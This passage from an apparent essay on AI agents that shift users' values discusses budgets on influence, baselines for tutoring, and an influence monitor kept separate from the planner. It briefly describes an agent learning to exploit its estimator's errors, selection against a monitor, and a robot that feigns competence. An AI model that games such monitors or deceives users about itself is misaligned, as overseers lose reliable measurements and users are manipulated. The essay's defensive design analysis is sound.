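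The paper's appendix raises further doubts, because it reports success rates of only 3% to 16% for 15 variants of BiCA, far below 85.5%, though they were supposedly tested in the same environment. The rate was 6% with tight budgets and 16% with loose ones. All the rates are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that each variant was run 32 times, not 500 times as the appendix states. If so, tight budgets produced two successes and loose budgets five, far too few to show whether tight budgets hurt.

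BiCA also includes a crude autonomy term, a penalty each time the instructor intervenes. The variant without this penalty did best of all 15 in unfamiliar conditions, succeeding 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the variant with a high penalty. These percentages appear to represent four and two successes out of ten runs. The number of interventions is also a poor measure of autonomy, since one well-timed remark can influence someone more than a dozen reminders.

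The human budget would be hard to apply to real people. Li and Song enforce it by adjusting the network that plays the human, but nobody can adjust a real programmer who relies too much on an assistant in this way. The agent would instead have to predict which of its own actions would take the person over budget, and avoid them. Li and Song acknowledge that their budgets don't determine how much influence on human thinking is appropriate, and that they tested only episodes of up to 80 steps.

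### Room for teaching and therapy

A strict limit on how far an AI may shift a person's interests can rule out good teaching. Suppose a student's interest in maths, on a scale from 0 to 1, would rise in a year by 0.20 with a human tutor, by 0.25 with an AI tutor, and not at all without either. If the result with the AI may differ from the baseline by at most 0.1, the AI tutor fails when the baseline is no tutor but passes when it is a human tutor, the baseline Kanwal and Tran suggest for education. An AI tutor that raised interest by 0.40 would fail against both baselines, although many parents would want it.

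An AI agent should have separate limits on how much it may change different aspects of a person. For example, a student using an AI tutor could allow large changes in their interest in maths but almost none in their politics, and the tutor's designers could set the limits accordingly. A companion app might call itself a therapist to get higher limits, so someone other than the app's developer would have to decide which limits apply.

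Therapy doesn't fit this scheme as well, because a patient often can't specify in advance what should change. The patient could instead agree to a period of treatment that ends with a review by someone who doesn't work for the company, and answer the reviewer's questions without the agent's help. This still allows large changes but makes it harder for the agent to approve its own work. It also costs more, which is acceptable if the precautions match the risk. Kanwal and Tran argue that requirements should grow with a system's influence, so an agent that remembers someone for years would need stronger safeguards than one whose effects are brief.

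### A monitor outside the planner

Limits and penalties both depend on an estimate of how the person is changing. An agent trained against that estimate may learn to exploit its errors, as the failure of the twelfth version of Meta's chatbot suggests.

One safeguard is to divide the work among three components. An estimator infers the person's mental state from cues, and a planner uses that estimate to choose actions. A separate influence monitor measures how much the person has changed, using evidence that is harder for the planner to affect, such as occasional questionnaires and comparisons with users of a different version of the system. The forecasting model that Carroll and colleagues built in 2022 could do part of the monitor's job before release by flagging a recommender for investigation, without becoming part of the recommender's reward.

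Separation helps only if developers also avoid using the monitor to choose which version to release. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of an assistant that all influence people equally, and the monitor's measurements have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The version with the lowest score will look about 0.19 better than average by chance. If the company releases that version and repeats the process every month, it will gradually select for whatever the monitor fails to measure. Retesting the chosen version on new people with a different questionnaire would expose most of the false improvement.

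A monitor can't reliably judge individual conversations. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves serious harmful influence, and the monitor detects 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. In a million conversations, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 49,950, so fewer than 2% of the flagged conversations would be harmful. Blocking every flagged conversation would mostly block harmless ones. The monitor is more useful for comparing versions of an agent or choosing which conversations a person should review.

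Reviewers need logs to interpret a warning. For each important action, the log should record what the estimator inferred about the user, what the planner did and what effect it predicted. In the tray example, the log would reveal the robot's feigned competence by showing that the robot predicted its chatter would raise trust but had no evidence that the chatter was true. Kanwal and Tran distinguish what the agent chooses from the interaction structure that its designers choose, such as how the interface frames options. If users change because of a default setting, retraining the agent won't help. Many language-model assistants make no explicit prediction about the user, so their developers would have to add one before they could log it.

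### Who can see the agent's model of a person

The user should be able to read and correct that model too. The owner who stopped letting the robot carry the wine glasses could see the entry "low trust" and, in a few seconds, change it to "these glasses are irreplaceable", a reason the robot couldn't work out from months of behaviour.

Showing people a description of themselves can change them. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often construct preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Someone who reads that they "value achievement over security" may start to act that way. Designers can reduce this risk by asking users to describe themselves first, then marking each entry in the system's description as a guess and showing the evidence for it.

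The same model is a serious privacy risk, because the estimator infers how someone feels from video and bodily signals. A robot could process the video on board and keep only the estimate. That would protect guests who never consented, but nobody could check later whether the estimate was right.

Monitoring slow drift in a user's values makes the conflict with privacy worse, because it requires a record from before the drift began. Annual questionnaire scores, stored on the user's device, would be enough to notice a large change and would reveal much less than years of conversations. They would still be a history of someone's values, which an advertiser or a government might want. Users should therefore be able to delete the scores, even though this would also remove the baseline needed to detect drift.

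Current rules for assistants address part of this problem. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) reports an example from OpenAI's latest rules for its models in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about a change of restaurant. ChatGPT must not mention the pregnancy that the user confided in another conversation. The rule in this example protects the user from disclosure to others, but it does not cover whether an agent may use such a confidence to influence the user who shared it.

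### Rules for the group

AI agents influence some people who have no account to adjust or model to inspect, such as a robot owner's housemate or a colleague who receives emails an assistant wrote. Protecting these people requires rules that apply to everyone in the group.

Osman proposes "value-aware" AI, which would identify and understand people's value systems, abide by them, and use them to explain its own behaviour and that of others. Osman and colleagues break a value down into properties that a program can check, and judge a norm by how much it promotes the value in the future states it leads to. In a simulated taxing game, their tools search for the tax rules that best promote equality. Related work lets agents judge a norm by other agents' values as well as their own.

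A household could apply the same method to norms about influence. One rule might let agents give reasons but not use guilt, and another might require an agent to say when it is trying to change someone's habits. A simulation could compare how often each rule leaves people with choices they understand and can reverse. The result would depend on how the designers define understanding, and values are hard to define even in narrow settings. Osman's team is asking doctors at a hospital in Barcelona to label whether each action in a set of patient cases promotes or harms four principles of medical ethics, including autonomy. An algorithm will then search for formulas that fit the labels.

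Value awareness does not by itself limit influence, and an agent that knows someone's values well is better placed to change them. Another of Osman's projects uses simulations to train firefighters, partly to align new recruits more closely with their department's values. That may be a good idea for people who chose to join a fire department, but it is still a system for changing what people value. The safeguard is mostly the requirement to explain behaviour in terms of values, and Osman says research on such explanations is still underdeveloped.

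People also need a way to contest what an agent does to them. The housemate should be able to find out that the robot keeps a model of them, get a person to examine the logs, and have someone with authority change the robot's behaviour. If many people raise the same complaint, the group can revise its norm. Zeng and colleagues warn that complicated organisation and shifting task boundaries in multi-agent systems can make it unclear who is accountable, so the rules should name a responsible person in advance. A ruling can require the model to be deleted, personalisation to be switched off or people to be given time without the agent, but it cannot restore their earlier values.

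### Developers' published rules

Few groups write their own rules for agents, so most people depend on the developers' rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced new rules organised around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency, which OpenAI added as a default, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

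The prohibitions on manipulation are older and stricter. In the previous version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) pledged not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found these prohibitions unchanged. They apply much more clearly to a propaganda campaign than to an assistant that gradually and unintentionally makes its users easier to please.

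A passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new Spec comes closer to addressing the co-adaptive problem. The passage criticises models that optimise for immediate approval, but also models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. A model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked and help them reflect, but it may not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as one they have already made. That rule would stop an assistant from steering Taylor into teaching on the prediction that Taylor would later be glad. It doesn't settle Alice's case, because she did decide to tell the assistant to refuse fast food.

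Under the Spec, as Mowshowitz summarises it, a model should also draw on its memory of the user's history without overgeneralising from it or revealing private information, and should do so silently or naturally where possible. Using memory silently makes conversation smoother, but it also hides the agent's model of the user when the user could correct it. A small marker that opens the relevant memory would preserve most of the smoothness.

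Written rules work only as far as training instils them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), citing Reuters, reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect its new Model Spec. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic similarly warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document, and promises to be open about the differences, for example in its reports on its models.

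Even perfect compliance might not be enough, because a thousand replies that each respect a user's agency could together still change that user's priorities.
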